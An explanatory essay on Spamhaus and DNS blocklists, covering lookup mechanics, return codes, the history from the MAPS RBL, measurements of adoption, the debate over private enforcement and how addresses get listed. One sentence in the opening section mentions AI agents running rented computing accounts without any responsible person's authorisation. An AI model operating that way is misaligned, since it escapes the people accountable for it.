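# Spamhaus and DNS blocklists as a private authority over internet abuse

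## What a DNS blocklist is and how a mail server uses one

A DNS blocklist, or DNSBL, is a list of internet addresses or domain names that its compiler associates with spam or other abuse. The compiler publishes it through the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, so that any server can check an entry with one quick query. Mail servers are the main users. When a machine tries to deliver mail from a listed address, the receiving server will often refuse it before any of the message is transmitted. The best-known lists come from the Spamhaus Project, a private non-profit organisation. No law obliges anyone to consult them, yet mail and network operators around the world use them to block traffic. Blocklists are therefore one of the older cases of private enforcement on the internet. They may also be a model for companies that rent out processors, which might share a list of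 customer accounts that AI agents appear to run without any responsible person's authorisation.

### Addresses, mail servers and spam

Every machine on the internet communicates from an IP address, a number that tells other machines where to send their replies. The older and still common form, IPv4, consists of four numbers between 0 and 255, as in 192.0.2.99. Regional registries hand out ranges of addresses to internet providers and hosting companies (firms that rent out servers or address space), which pass them on to customers. The notation 192.0.2.0/24 stands for the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. Much of the trouble with blocklists arises because an address identifies a point on somebody's network, and only indirectly a person. A stranger may take over an address the day after a customer gives it up, and hundreds of people may share one address because they send their mail through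 the same server.

A mail server is a computer that accepts, stores and forwards email. To deliver a message, the sender's mail server connects to the recipient's, and the two go through a short exchange defined by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). SMTP allows any machine to connect to any mail server and offer it mail without prior arrangement.

Spam exploits that openness. Spamhaus defines spam in its *FAQs* as "Unsolicited Bulk Email". A message must be both unsolicited, meaning the recipient gave no verifiable permission, and bulk, meaning it was sent as one of many. The definition does not depend on the message's content or legality, so a lawful advertisement can be spam.

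The Domain Name System (DNS) exists mainly to translate names into IP addresses. Whoever controls a domain such as example.com runs, or pays someone to run, servers that answer queries about every name ending in it. A computer sends its query to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and keeps a copy for a while to reuse. Answers come in several types of record, including A records, which hold an IP address, and TXT records, which hold free text. If the name does not exist, the reply is the code NXDOMAIN.

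### Who Spamhaus is

Steve Linford founded the Spamhaus Project in London in 1998 and incorporated it as a British not-for-profit limited company, according to Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998*. It published its first blocklist in 2001, four years after two American engineers started the list that introduced the technique. Spamhaus has had its seat in Andorra since 2019 and had 38 employees in 2021, according to ICANNWiki's *The Spamhaus Project*. Spamhaus says it protects 4.5 billion users.

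A separate company, Spamhaus Technology Limited of London, sells the data. Spamhaus' *privacy notice* of June 2026 lists sister companies in the United States and Ireland. Small, non-commercial mail operators can use the data for free, but internet providers, large corporate networks and makers of commercial spam filters need a subscription. The Project used to serve the free users from its own public servers, but Spamhaus is winding that service down and offering free accounts with the company instead.

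### One lookup, step by step

Levine (2010) described the lookup procedure in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, written for the Internet Research Task Force, a research body that works alongside the internet's standards organisation. The document is informational, not a formal standard, but blocklists and mail software follow its conventions. A blocklist stores addresses as though they were domain names, so the existing DNS can distribute the list.

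A receiver here means any mail or network operator that consults a blocklist and decides what to do with listed traffic. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to a receiver that uses Spamhaus' combined list, whose domain is zen.spamhaus.org.

1. The receiver's server notes the connecting address. A spammer can forge the sender's name in a message without effort, but a machine that gave a false IP address would never get the replies it needs to continue the exchange.
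2. The server reverses the order of the four numbers and appends the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org. Domain names run from the specific on the left to the general on the right and IP addresses run the other way, hence the reversal.
3. The server asks its resolver for the A record of that name. If the resolver has no recent copy, it fetches the answer from one of the list's own DNS servers.
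4. If 192.0.2.99 is not on the list, no such name exists and NXDOMAIN comes back. This is the normal result for legitimate mail, and the exchange continues.
5. If the address is on the list, an A record comes back with a value such as 127.0.0.2. The server can also ask for the TXT record, which holds the reason for the listing or a link to a page about it. Receivers often copy that text into the error message that they return to the sender.

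Addresses beginning with 127, such as 127.0.0.2, always refer to the machine that uses them. Levine recommends them so that a program that mistakes the answer for a real address won't send traffic to other machines. The same procedure works for the newer IPv6 addresses, where the server reverses 32 digits instead of four numbers, and for lists of domain names, where it puts the suspect domain in front of the list's own.

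Checking a blocklist adds little delay. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* put the typical response time in the low milliseconds, and the local resolver answers repeat queries itself. Spamhaus rebuilds its main list every five minutes, according to the *Frequently asked questions* on that list, and distributes it through more than 80 servers around the world. Large receivers usually keep a synchronised copy of the whole list on their own network instead of querying for each address. When receivers do query, the blocklist operator can estimate from its logs how much mail a given address sends.

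### Return codes

Many operators publish several lists under one domain and give each a different final number in the answer, such as the 2 in 127.0.0.2, so that one query shows which lists an address is on. A query for an address on two Spamhaus lists returns two A records in the same reply.

Under Levine's rule, a mail server must treat any A record as a listing. Spamhaus departs from this rule by also returning codes for problems with the query. The code 127.255.255.252 means a misspelt list name, 127.255.255.254 means a query that came through a public resolver such as Google's or Cloudflare's, and 127.255.255.255 means too many queries. A server that follows Levine's rule will take these codes for listings and reject all mail, and Spamhaus reports that some servers do this. Yet Spamhaus' own guide for users of its data, *SMTP session phases*, recommends rejecting on any code in the range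 127.0.0.0/8, which includes the error codes.

Misspelling the list's domain can have the same effect if the wrong domain's servers answer every query with an address. An internet provider can also cause it by replacing "no such name" responses with the address of an advertising page. As a safeguard, every IPv4 list must contain a test entry for 127.0.0.2 and must never contain one for 127.0.0.1. A receiver that checks both periodically will detect when the answers it gets are no longer reliable.

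### The Spamhaus lists

Which list a receiver should consult depends on how far the mail exchange has got. At the initial connection, the receiver knows only the other machine's IP address. The connecting server then gives its own name (the HELO command), the sender's address and the recipient's address, which engineers call the envelope. After that, it sends the message itself, with its headers and body. The table uses the codes in Spamhaus' *Available Zones* and the stages in the guide to SMTP sessions.

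| List and launch year | What it contains | Return code | When a receiver checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBL, Spamhaus Blocklist (2001) | Addresses and ranges that Spamhaus' investigators connect with spam operations, their hosting or other abuse | 127.0.0.2 | At connection; later for addresses in headers and links |
| CSS, Combined Spam Sources (2009) | Addresses that automated systems have observed sending spam; distributed as part of the SBL | 127.0.0.3 | As for the SBL |
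| XBL, Exploits Blocklist (2004) | Single addresses of computers infected with malware or hijacked for remote control | 127.0.0.4 | At connection; later for addresses in headers and links |
| PBL, Policy Blocklist (2007) | Ranges, many of them home connections, that should not deliver mail directly | 127.0.0.10 (network owner's entry) or 127.0.0.11 (Spamhaus' entry) | At connection only |
| DROP | Whole ranges under the control of spam or cybercrime operations | 127.0.0.9, always in addition to the SBL's code | At connection; network operators also use it to refuse all traffic |
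| DBL, Domain Blocklist (2010) | Domain names with a poor reputation | 127.0.1.2 to 127.0.1.6; 127.0.1.102 to 127.0.1.106 for legitimate domains that others have abused | From the envelope onwards, including links in the body |
| ZEN | SBL, CSS, XBL and PBL together | The code of each list that matches | At connection, in a single query |

A team of investigators maintains the SBL, the most laborious of the lists. It holds 30,000 to 40,000 listings on average, some of which cover ranges of addresses. ZEN is the only list most receivers need to query at the connection stage. According to Spamhaus, it is named after Linford's German Shepherd.

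An entry means something different on each list. An SBL entry connects an address with abuse, while an XBL entry usually means that a computer's owner is a victim. A PBL entry does not imply wrongdoing. It marks addresses, such as those of a provider's broadband customers, whose mail should go out through the provider's own mail server, so a home computer that contacts other mail servers directly is probably infected. Spamhaus warns website owners not to block visitors with the PBL, because they would lose many legitimate ones. The DBL uses codes to make a similar distinction among its own entries. Codes above 127.0.1.100 mark legitimate domains that somebody has hacked or misused, and Spamhaus advises receivers to use those codes only for scoring links in the body of a message.

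### Rejecting, tagging and scoring

A mail server that gets a positive answer can reject the message during the SMTP exchange with an error code, or accept it and tag it for the junk folder or further filtering. It can also treat the listing as one piece of evidence among many, adding points to the message's score and acting only when the total passes a threshold.

Spamhaus recommends rejecting mail from any address on ZEN at the connection stage. Its *DNSBLs and email filtering* (2021) points out that a receiver which does this never has to download, store or scan the spam, and scanning takes the most resources. Mistakes are also easier to notice, because the sending server gets the rejection immediately and can notify its user, who can then find out what is wrong. A message in a junk folder may sit there without either side knowing. Accepting the mail and returning it later is worse, because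 spammers forge the sender's address and the returned message goes to a bystander.

Spamhaus recommends a milder response later in the exchange. If a listed address appears only in the headers, because it belongs to a machine that handled the message earlier, Spamhaus suggests adding to the message's spam score. It tells receivers never to count a PBL listing there, because the PBL includes home connections, and people legitimately send mail from those connections through a provider's server.

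Receivers differ in how much weight they give a match. Apache SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, includes ZEN in its default configuration and converts a match into points. *DNSBL lookup*, a documentation page for the open-source mail server maddy, shows a sample list worth one point, with default thresholds of one point for quarantine and 9,999 for rejection, so a match there would quarantine a message but practically never reject it. A manual from the software vendor Deeztek gives the SBL a weight of three, the CSS four, the XBL six and the PBL eight. The PBL thus counts most, even though a listing there is not an accusation of abuse. Spamhaus had no say in that choice, which is defensible for a receiver worried about infected home computers.

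### Who does the blocking

Receivers block messages using lists that blocklist operators publish. Spamhaus cannot stop a message itself because it has no equipment on the path between sender and recipient. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, a companion to Levine's document, write that a blocklist without users "does not block (or otherwise impair) email". They say that operators express an opinion, and that an administrator who acts on it does so voluntarily, must understand the list's policies beforehand and remains responsible for the result. Spamhaus describes its role the same way in a text that the mail-hosting firm Very Good Email reprinted as *How blocklists work*. It says that the receiver asks a question and Spamhaus answers it, but has no control over what happens next.

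This position is convenient for an organisation that makes enemies, but it accurately describes the technology. A receiver can exempt an address from the check, ignore a particular code or stop using the list at any time.

The receiver decides how to treat mail from listed addresses, while the list's operator decides which addresses to list. This division is harder to see in daily operation. Once an administrator has chosen a list, software applies each new entry within minutes, and nobody at the receiver looks at the evidence. Levine describes this as "entrusting part of his or her server management" to the people who run the list. He also observes that mail servers most often treat every code on a combined list alike, in which case they do not distinguish a spammer from a home connection.

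To a listed sender, the blocklist's operator and the mail server that uses the list can look like the same authority. *Microsoft using Spamhaus Lists* (Laura, 2018), a post on the email blog Word to the Wise, reproduces a rejection notice from one of Microsoft's mail servers. According to the notice, the sender's machine had been "blocked using Spamhaus", and he was directed to Spamhaus' website to request removal. Microsoft's server had blocked the mail, and Microsoft could have made an exception for him. But only Spamhaus could take his machine's address off the list, which would also remove every other receiver's grounds for using the list to refuse his mail.

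## How mail and network operators came to follow lists they do not control

### The first list

Paul Vixie, an American engineer who had co-written a book about the mail program sendmail, began by blocking spam on his own machines. He told a Harvard class that he started his list to block Cyber Promotions, a bulk mailer that was bouncing its messages through intermediate servers to avoid being blocked (class notes, Berkman Center, *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, 1999). At first he added people when they spammed him. Other operators followed his lead, and he and another engineer, Dave Rand, founded the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) to run the list, which became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL).

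The early list worked in routers, which pass traffic between networks and use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Vixie's BGP feed supplied dead-end routes for spammers' networks, so a subscriber lost all contact with those networks, including their web pages. In September 1997 Randy Bush posted *BGP blackholing spam* to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), urging fellow operators to take the feed, pass it on and donate to Vixie's company. Subscribers had to indemnify Vixie, agreeing to bear the cost if their use of the feed got him into legal trouble.

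Some providers could not go that far. Dave Stoddard, who worked for one, wrote on the same mailing list the following January that his customers demanded access to the "entire Internet". Rand answered that the list was also available through the DNS. That version affected only email, needed no licence and took seconds to install.

*History Question* (Vixie, 2008) traces the DNS version to 3 October 1997, when Vixie's colleague Eric Ziegast was tidying up the company's sendmail configuration. Ziegast disliked rejecting all traffic from listed networks when rejecting their mail would do, so he converted the router file into DNS records and wrote four lines of sendmail rules to look addresses up. Blocklists still use this technique.

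In April 1998 somebody asked Vixie to expand the list to include networks that attackers were using to amplify floods of junk traffic. He declined in *SMURF amplifier block list* (Vixie, 1998), partly because MAPS had no money or staff to spare. His other reason was that the list's strength, which he measured by its number of subscribers, depended on its narrow purpose. He wrote that everybody understood mail abuse and agreed it was bad, but that the same was not true of the amplifiers.

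Legislators had left spam largely unregulated. Salon (1998) reported in October that Congress had failed to pass any spam law, although California and Washington state had. By late 1999, according to the Harvard notes, MAPS was adding about 80 spammers a week and removing half as many, with three full-time staff and five volunteers. *So What's MAPS Really All About*, an undated article in the trade publication Chief Marketer, put the staff at about 20 and gave a rough estimate that 40% of internet users had providers or employers who used Vixie's data.

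### From MAPS to Spamhaus

MAPS let anyone use the RBL for free until 2001, when it began to require a contract and, from many users, payment. A former employee, writing on the blog Spam Resource that August, understood that free use was straining the organisation's resources. He also predicted that fewer receivers would use the list, so a listing would hurt less and the companies on it would have less reason to reform.

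Spamhaus also launched its first blocklist that year, and anybody could query it for free, within limits. Some of the receivers who left MAPS probably moved to it, though this is an inference from the dates. Vixie (2004), in *BGP list of phishing sites*, noted that the RBL was "alive and well" and still available as a router feed, for a fee. The security company Trend Micro later took over the business. Levine (2025), in *blocklists Amazon AWS cloudfront WAF block*, told NANOG's members that Spamhaus was "clearly the leader" in the field and that Trend Micro's descendant of the RBL was "perhaps" second.

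The largest figure for Spamhaus' reach, 4.5 billion mailboxes, comes from Spamhaus itself, whose website still gave it in August 2025. The figure does not distinguish providers that reject mail that matches a list from those that only add a point or two to its spam score.

Public evidence about individual mailbox providers is patchy. Suped's *Which mailbox providers use Spamhaus listings to block email* (2025, updated September 2026) finds good evidence that Microsoft's consumer and business mail services reject messages because of Spamhaus listings. The American provider Comcast documents an error code for such rejections. Apple and Google's Gmail, two very large services, publish no such rule. Postmastery's *PoMa Benchmark Q4* (2025) names Spamhaus listings among the common problems at Microsoft's Outlook, in a quarter when Outlook's delivery rate was 99.78%. Both firms advise senders on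 getting their mail delivered, so they see many of these cases and have a reason to stress them.

### Why receivers adopt a list

A receiver benefits from a blocklist the day it starts using one, even if no other receiver uses it, unlike remedies that help nobody until many parties cooperate. The benefit can be large because spam makes up nearly half of all email, or some 160 billion messages a day, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology.

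*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examines traffic that passes through residential proxies, home internet connections that spammers and others use to hide where their traffic comes from. When receiving servers refused spam sent this way, the reason was an IP blocklist in 30.19% of cases and the content of the message in 69.49%. Spammers use these connections largely because they can switch to a new address whenever a receiver blocks the old one, so blocklists presumably stop a larger share of the spam that comes from fixed addresses.

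Blocklists are easy to adopt. A lookup takes milliseconds, and even in 1998 setting one up took only a few lines of configuration. Few organisations could compile their own list. Spamhaus says it analyses 7.5 million IP addresses and 3 million domains every day, which a company with one mail server and a part-time administrator could not do.

Spamhaus gives small operators free access to its lists and charges large ones. The free users make the lists a standard part of running a mail server, and the large ones supply the money that MAPS lacked in its early years. Spamhaus separates the two groups by query volume. Its *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* says that operators who exceed the free limit will receive error codes, and invites them to sign up for the commercial service, which has real-time updates and additional lists. An operator whose server already depends on the data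 will find it easier to pay than to replace it.

Free access also has conditions that an operator can miss. In 2024 Spamhaus warned people who queried its old public servers through the network of GoDaddy, a large hosting company, to change their settings. If they did not, their mail servers might block all of their mail or none of it at some point after 26 September.

Mail software removes most of the remaining effort. According to Spamhaus, the filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd and most current mail servers can easily query its lists. LWN, a news site for Linux users, explains that SpamAssassin's default set may even include lists that are only "free for some", since these work for a large share of its users. One setting switches off every blocklist at once, but an administrator who never looks at it will use several lists by default.

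Receivers also see few of the mistakes. An administrator notices less spam, but if the list wrongly blocks a customer's invoice, the rejection notice goes to the customer, and the person expecting the invoice may assume that nobody sent it. Levine wrote of Spamhaus' DROP list that he had "never had reason to think it blocked traffic I want". He is an expert and may well be right, but a receiver would often have the same impression of a list that made occasional errors. The people harmed by those errors mostly have no say in which list the receiver uses.

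The last reason is that a receiver can easily stop using a list. An administrator who finds that it blocks too much can remove a line of configuration the same afternoon. In practice, many never review the decision. In January 2008 Vixie remarked that mail servers were still querying the original RBL domain, which by then published no listings. He made sure that every query got the answer "not listed", because he did not want to bounce anybody's mail just to tell administrators that the list had gone. The lookups were useless to those servers, and their owners had not noticed. Receivers are free to stop using a list, but that is weak evidence that those who keep using it are still making a choice.

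### Why a few lists matter and hundreds do not

Anybody can start a blocklist, and Levine counts hundreds. The DNS format made this easy from the beginning. ORBS, an early rival of the RBL, automatically tested whether mail servers would relay strangers' messages and, without notice, listed those that did. According to the Harvard notes, ORBS spread because receivers who had set up their servers for the RBL could add a second list with little work.

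The same ease of use tends to lead receivers to rely on the same few lists. Once a receiver has a good list, a second mostly repeats its entries and adds errors of its own, so there is little reason to use many. Defaults in mail software also direct new users to lists that are already popular.

Popularity also improves a blocklist's data, so a new list with few users has less information to draw on. More users mean fuller query logs, and some customers send the operator extra information. For example, the Polish hosting company cyber_Folks shares basic data about its mail connections with Spamhaus in return for better-targeted protection (Spamhaus, 2025).

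A blocklist's quality is also hard to judge from outside. Levine argues that operators cannot publish exact rules. If a list blocked any source whose traffic was more than 5% bad, spammers would add enough harmless messages to bring theirs down to 4.9999%. Receivers therefore have to rely on the operator's reputation, which a new operator doesn't have.

Senders reinforce the pattern. Twilio, which sends mail for other businesses, advises customers in *Blocklist provider insights* to check which lists are causing rejections and deal with those. It adds that listings that cause no rejections might not be relevant. Senders therefore act quickly to resolve a Spamhaus listing but may ignore one on a small list, whatever it accuses them of.

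At the Harvard class, Vixie predicted that the market would consolidate and hoped to gather other lists under MAPS. David Post, a law professor at Temple University, expected many lists to survive because people disagree about what counts as spam. Both were partly right, since many lists exist but few have any influence. Spamhaus, now the leader, had not yet published a blocklist when they spoke.

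### Measuring use from outside

Most organisations keep quiet about which lists their firewalls use. Li, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Clairvoyance*, found a way to work it out without asking. Each packet of data sent under IPv4 carries an identification number. Some older operating systems, including Windows up to version 7, take these numbers from a single counter that rises by one with every packet, whoever the recipient is. Anybody who contacts such a machine twice can tell how many packets it sent in between. The test uses this as follows:

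1. The researchers' computer sends the target machine an unexpected packet. The target replies with a packet that rejects the connection, numbered, say, 100.
2. The researchers' computer sends another packet but forges the source address, using one from a blocklist.
3. If the packet arrives, the target sends its rejection to the listed address and uses up number 101. If a firewall blocks the listed address, the target receives nothing and sends nothing.
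4. The researchers' computer contacts the target again under its own address. A reply numbered 102 means that the forged packet got through, and 101 means that something blocked it.

The researchers sent ten forged packets per test to guard against lost packets and unrelated traffic. They found 222,782 suitable machines in the United States, spread over 3,371 separately run networks (autonomous systems). From more than 100 public blocklists, they picked the nine that seemed most widely used in a preliminary test. In December 2019 they ran three rounds of tests, each with 25 new addresses per list that appeared on no other public list in their collection. They counted a machine as using a list only if it blocked every sampled address in every round. Two universities they contacted afterwards confirmed the results for their own networks.

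| Blocklist | Machines using it | Networks they belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus DROP | 4,142 | 50 |
| Spamhaus EDROP (an extension of DROP) | 1,272 | 25 |
| DShield Top Blocklist | 223 | 18 |
| Emerging Threats, compromised hosts | 116 | 15 |
| Binary Defense ban list | 85 | 3 |
| Feodo IP Blocklist | 64 | 16 |
| Snort IP Filter List | 52 | 11 |
| Blocklist.de | 36 | 8 |
| Tor IP Blocklist | 24 | 8 |
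| Any of the nine | 4,253 | 77 |

About 1.9% of the machines used any of the nine lists, and 97% of those used Spamhaus' DROP. The 97% figure probably exaggerates Spamhaus' lead, because a few large networks may account for many of the machines. Counted by network, DROP's share is 50 out of 77, or 65%, which is still more than twice the share of any list from another organisation.

The 1.9% is a lower bound. The method works only on machines with old software and little traffic, whose owners are unlikely to be the most careful about security, and it cannot detect firewalls that block only outgoing traffic. Another 21.2% of the machines blocked at least one listed address without matching any list completely. Li and colleagues could explain only a small part of this partial blocking. Some machines blocked whole countries, and 871 consistently blocked more than half of the sampled addresses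 from at least one list, perhaps through a commercial product that repackages public lists.

The study also measured the use of DROP to refuse all traffic from listed ranges, a more drastic step than rejecting email. Far fewer operators can be expected to take it.

A newer and much larger count for email comes from bounce messages, which often name the blocklist that led the receiving server to refuse a message. Researchers working with Coremail, a Chinese company that runs email for more than 20,000 businesses, examined 190 million bounce messages from a 15-month period. The messages showed that mail servers under 307,244 domains used a blocklist, and that over 90% of those domains relied on Spamhaus. The count includes only servers that refused mail from Coremail's customers and gave the reason, so it misses those that use a list only for scoring messages. It is still the best independent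 evidence that Spamhaus dominates mail filtering.

### Whether anybody consented

The usual defence of blocklists is that the receiver does the blocking, so a list operator such as Spamhaus governs nobody. The owner of a mail server may refuse mail for any reason, including a stranger's advice. A former MAPS employee said in 2001 that MAPS had to be "invited".

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor then at Harvard, disagreed early. In *The Spam Wars* (1998), a column for the magazine *Industry Standard*, he called the people behind the lists vigilantes. He argued that rules about whose mail gets through are fundamental policy for the internet, and that a private group had made them in a setting where nobody could dissent without punishment. He admitted that he did not know what should replace this arrangement.

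In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, a review of Lessig's book on the regulation of cyberspace, Post (2000) answered that one could just as well call the vigilantes activists. He had already described MAPS as coordinating "a kind of group boycott" in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace*, an article he had first put online by March 1999. He didn't think this description counted against MAPS. He accepted Lessig's premise that technical rules embody important values but denied that a political body must therefore choose them. His comparison was the English language, which shapes social life as deeply as any software does, yet develops through countless separate decisions without anyone wanting a ministry to plan it. In Post's view, rules about mail could develop in the same way, with each provider choosing among competing lists.

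At the Harvard class, Post added that if private lists did not decide what counts as spam, a statute would have to. A government can seize property and send people to jail, while a blocklist can only persuade others to shun somebody. Vixie would have preferred a law but thought that Congress would never pass one. He also conceded that the project sounded "pretty bad" viewed objectively, because one man could cut off a massive part of the internet without any accountability.

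MIT's network manager, whose university had been on both the RBL and ORBS, objected that internet providers subscribe to a list and impose it on their customers. The property argument does not address this objection. Anyone in Cambridge who wanted broadband had to buy it from one company, MediaOne, and if MediaOne used the list, it applied to them too. Jonathan Zittrain, who was leading the class, doubted that customers knew enough about blocklists to choose a provider on that basis.

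Post replied that people could switch providers, or keep their provider and use a separate email service such as Hotmail. He added that voters are poorly informed too. These points are fair about markets in general, but they look optimistic given an example in his own review. He imagined that Temple University used the RBL and a friend's provider was on it, so mail between them would disappear in both directions before delivery. Neither of them chose the list, and a professor is unlikely to change universities because of it.

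Netanel (2000), in *Cyberspace Self-Governance*, made the general version of this objection when he disputed the idea that the freedom to go elsewhere can replace democratic government online. He argued that leaving may be harder than advocates of this idea assume, and that people's choices as consumers can harm others who have no part in them. The second point applies closely to blocklists. A provider that adopts a list bargains at most with its own customers, and the sender whose mail it refuses is not a customer of anyone involved.

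The defenders tell senders that nobody has a right to have a stranger accept their mail. This is persuasive when one receiver refuses, but less so when most receivers refuse at the same moment because of the same entry. A sender can ignore one administrator's opinion, but an opinion that thousands of servers apply automatically works as a rule for anyone who needs to send email. The people who ran the early lists did not really treat them as mere opinions either. Vixie called the RBL a "weapon" in 1998, and the former MAPS employee worried about losing the "clout" that made listed companies change their practices.

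Lessig returned to the subject in *A Bounty on Spammers* (2002), a column for eWeek, complaining more specifically that some lists offered no appeal. One of these, SPEWS, told administrators that they could not contact it. He wanted a person to decide whether somebody had broken the rules before any punishment followed, and he proposed a law that would make spammers label their messages and pay $10,000 to the first person who tracked down an offender. A list with human review and a working appeal would address much of this criticism, but not his original objection that no private group should hold the power at all.

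Post's position depended on competition. He told the class that he would worry more if there were only one list, or if most people in a country had only one or two providers to choose from. He would be really bothered if Microsoft built a blocklist into its software. Microsoft's mail services now reject messages because of Spamhaus listings, and Spamhaus has no rival of similar weight. By the standard he set in 1999, the consent argument has weakened.

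This arrangement has survived because receivers can still abandon a list, and the decline of the RBL suggests that they do so when a list becomes expensive or inconvenient. The risk of losing receivers restrains how a blocklist operator treats them. It protects wrongly listed senders much less, because the receivers who could leave in response will usually never hear of the mistake.

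## How an address gets listed

Receivers rarely look at individual entries, so the accuracy of their blocking depends on how the blocklist operator decides what to list. At Spamhaus, software adds addresses to the XBL and the CSS when it detects suspicious traffic, while investigators add entries to the SBL case by case. The PBL lists address ranges that, according to network owners or Spamhaus, should not send mail directly. The table sets out the procedures as Spamhaus describes them.

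| | Automated (XBL, CSS) | Investigated (SBL) | Declared (PBL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Software, under rules that Spamhaus sets | A Spamhaus investigator | The network's owner, or Spamhaus if the owner has declared nothing |
| Evidence | Suspicious traffic at spamtraps and other sensors | A case connecting the address with spam or other abuse | No evidence of abuse; the range is not meant to send mail directly |
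| Warning | None in the published procedure | Email to the network or hosting company at the time of listing; sometimes an earlier "informational" listing | None to the people using the addresses |
| Duration | CSS: normally three days after the last detection; XBL: an unstated period after the activity stops | No fixed term | Until the owner or Spamhaus changes the entry |
| What an outsider can see | That the address is on the list, and the general kinds of behaviour that lead there | A numbered record with details of the case | Whether the owner or Spamhaus made the entry |

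### Spamtraps and sensors

Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk, and spamtraps can show both. A spamtrap is an email address that no real person uses, so any message sent to it is unsolicited. The sender probably copied the address from a web page, guessed it or bought it in a list. If many traps receive the same message, it is also bulk.

Traps work only while they are secret, because a spammer who could identify them would delete them from his list and go on mailing everybody else. Word to the Wise wrote in *What causes Spamhaus CSS listings* (2012) that it believed Spamhaus kept its trap addresses private and did not sign them up for mail. If Spamhaus did sign them up, mail to a trap would not show that the sender was spamming.

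A trap can catch careless senders too. Shops that email receipts sometimes get a customer's address wrong, and the wrong address may be a trap. *Fifty questions for Spamhaus with our answers*, a post on the blog of the email company MailChannels, argues that Spamhaus would not mind the odd misdirected receipt, and that the problem was stores that went on to send marketing to the same address. Spamhaus advises senders to use double opt-in, which means emailing each new address a request for confirmation and keeping only those whose owners respond. This keeps traps off the mailing list because they never respond.

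For the XBL, automated tools also watch working mail servers in near-real time for patterns typical of infected computers. Spamhaus' *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)* names several behaviours that can lead to a listing, including guessing passwords in bulk, sending mail with stolen logins, changing identity rapidly while delivering mail, and frequently contacting a sinkhole, a server that security researchers run in place of one that used to control malware.

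These signals are indirect, and a healthy machine can produce some of them. Plesk, a control panel for web servers, has a setting that makes a server identify itself by the domain name of whichever customer is sending mail. If many customers share one address, the machine appears to keep changing its name, as a certain type of spambot does. Spamhaus warns that this setting can lead to an XBL listing. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among several mail servers behind one address, can also make that address look infected.

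### Automated listings

The XBL holds about 2 million entries, and Spamhaus reports 650,000 new detections a day. Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* reports that the CSS has 2 to 4 million entries and adds 300,000 to 400,000 a day. Investigators could not review about a million cases a day, so Spamhaus' staff set the rules and software applies them. Spamhaus says a CSS listing always results from "multiple events and heuristics", so a single message to a trap should not be enough, but it does not say how many events are required.

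Entries on both lists expire automatically. A CSS entry normally expires three days after the last detection, though chronic abuse can extend this. Spamhaus gives no period for the XBL, but its figures suggest a short one. If every detection produced a new entry and the list stayed the same size, the average entry would last about three days. Expiry makes sense because detections go out of date when owners clean infected computers or providers give old addresses to new customers.

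For IPv6, the CSS lists blocks of addresses instead of single ones, because a spammer could otherwise use a new address for every message. The smallest block it lists is a /64, which contains more than 18 billion billion addresses and is the least that a provider should normally assign to one customer. But some providers put several customers in the same /64, and Spamhaus tells customers of the hosting company Linode to ask for their own block.

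A listed party learns little about what triggered an automated entry. In August 2025 the CSS listed the server that runs NANOG's mailing list, where network engineers have discussed blocklists since the 1990s. Fields (2025), responding for the list's administrators in *NANOG Mailing List IPV4 hosts are in Spamhaus RBL*, wrote that he was unsure why the server was listed "and they don't give much info". The server sent only the list's own mail. The entry was gone by the next morning. Fields complained that subscribers often click "report spam" when they want to unsubscribe, but nobody in the exchange established that this caused the listing.

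### Snowshoe spamming

A filter that looks for large volumes from one address will miss a spammer who sends a little from each of many. This technique is called snowshoe spamming, because a snowshoe spreads a walker's weight over a wide area. A million messages split among a thousand addresses might look like newsletters from a thousand small businesses. In CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam* (2014), a former member of a filtering team recalls that in 2009 five more addresses or domains seemed to come into use within minutes of each block.

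Spamhaus launched the CSS that year in response. *Announcing the Spamhaus CSS* explained how the organisation recognised snowshoe operations. Their servers identified themselves properly, and their mail looked like ordinary marketing except that it arrived at spamtraps. The addresses had no registered user or belonged to small companies that nobody at Spamhaus had heard of. The domains were often registered through services that hide the owner's name. Plenty of honest new businesses are also unknown and register their domains privately, so the mail to spamtraps presumably mattered most.

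Investigators had been listing these addresses by hand on the SBL, which was too slow. The CSS, whose initials then stood for Composite Snow-Shoe, automated the work:

1. Software detected an address sending snowshoe spam and listed that single address.
2. The entry stayed until a few days after the address and its near neighbours had stopped. A spammer therefore gained little by resting one address while using the next.
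3. The SBL team received the same data, so investigators could list the whole range and try to find out who was behind it.

Spamhaus has since renamed the list Combined Spam Sources (CSS) and widened it to include compromised servers and senders with poor "list hygiene", who fail to keep bad addresses off their mailing lists. The same return code can now mean deliberate evasion or a misconfigured server, so recipients can infer less about the sender from it than they could in 2009, when a listing was a fairly specific accusation.

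### Investigated listings

An investigator can list an address on the SBL even if no spam has come from it. Spamhaus's stated grounds include hosting websites advertised in spam, selling software that harvests email addresses, running fake bank login pages and controlling infected computers. Another is "bulletproof" hosting, in which a company assures abusive customers, explicitly or tacitly, that they won't lose service. A tacit assurance leaves no trace in network traffic, so an investigator has to infer it, presumably from how the company has handled earlier complaints.

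Under Spamhaus' published standard, an address must "appear to Spamhaus" to be controlled by spammers or abusers, used by them or available for their use. This leaves the decision to Spamhaus' judgement. Spamhaus holds no hearing beforehand, but emails the responsible network when it makes the listing. It identifies that network from the registry's top-level assignment, so if a small hosting company rents its range from a larger one, the notice may go to the larger one. The customer using the address depends on these companies to pass the message on.

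Spamhaus sometimes publishes an informational listing first. It doesn't block anything but warns the network that a proper listing may follow.

Levine (2021) says in *IP reputation lookup* that Spamhaus starts an SBL listing with a single address and may expand it if it sees a pattern of abuse. An SBL entry has no published expiry date, and the network has to request removal once it has dealt with the problem.

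Each SBL record has a number, and anyone can look up its details on Spamhaus' website. A listed party can therefore read the accusation and answer it, which is hardly possible with a CSS entry.

### The register of spam operations

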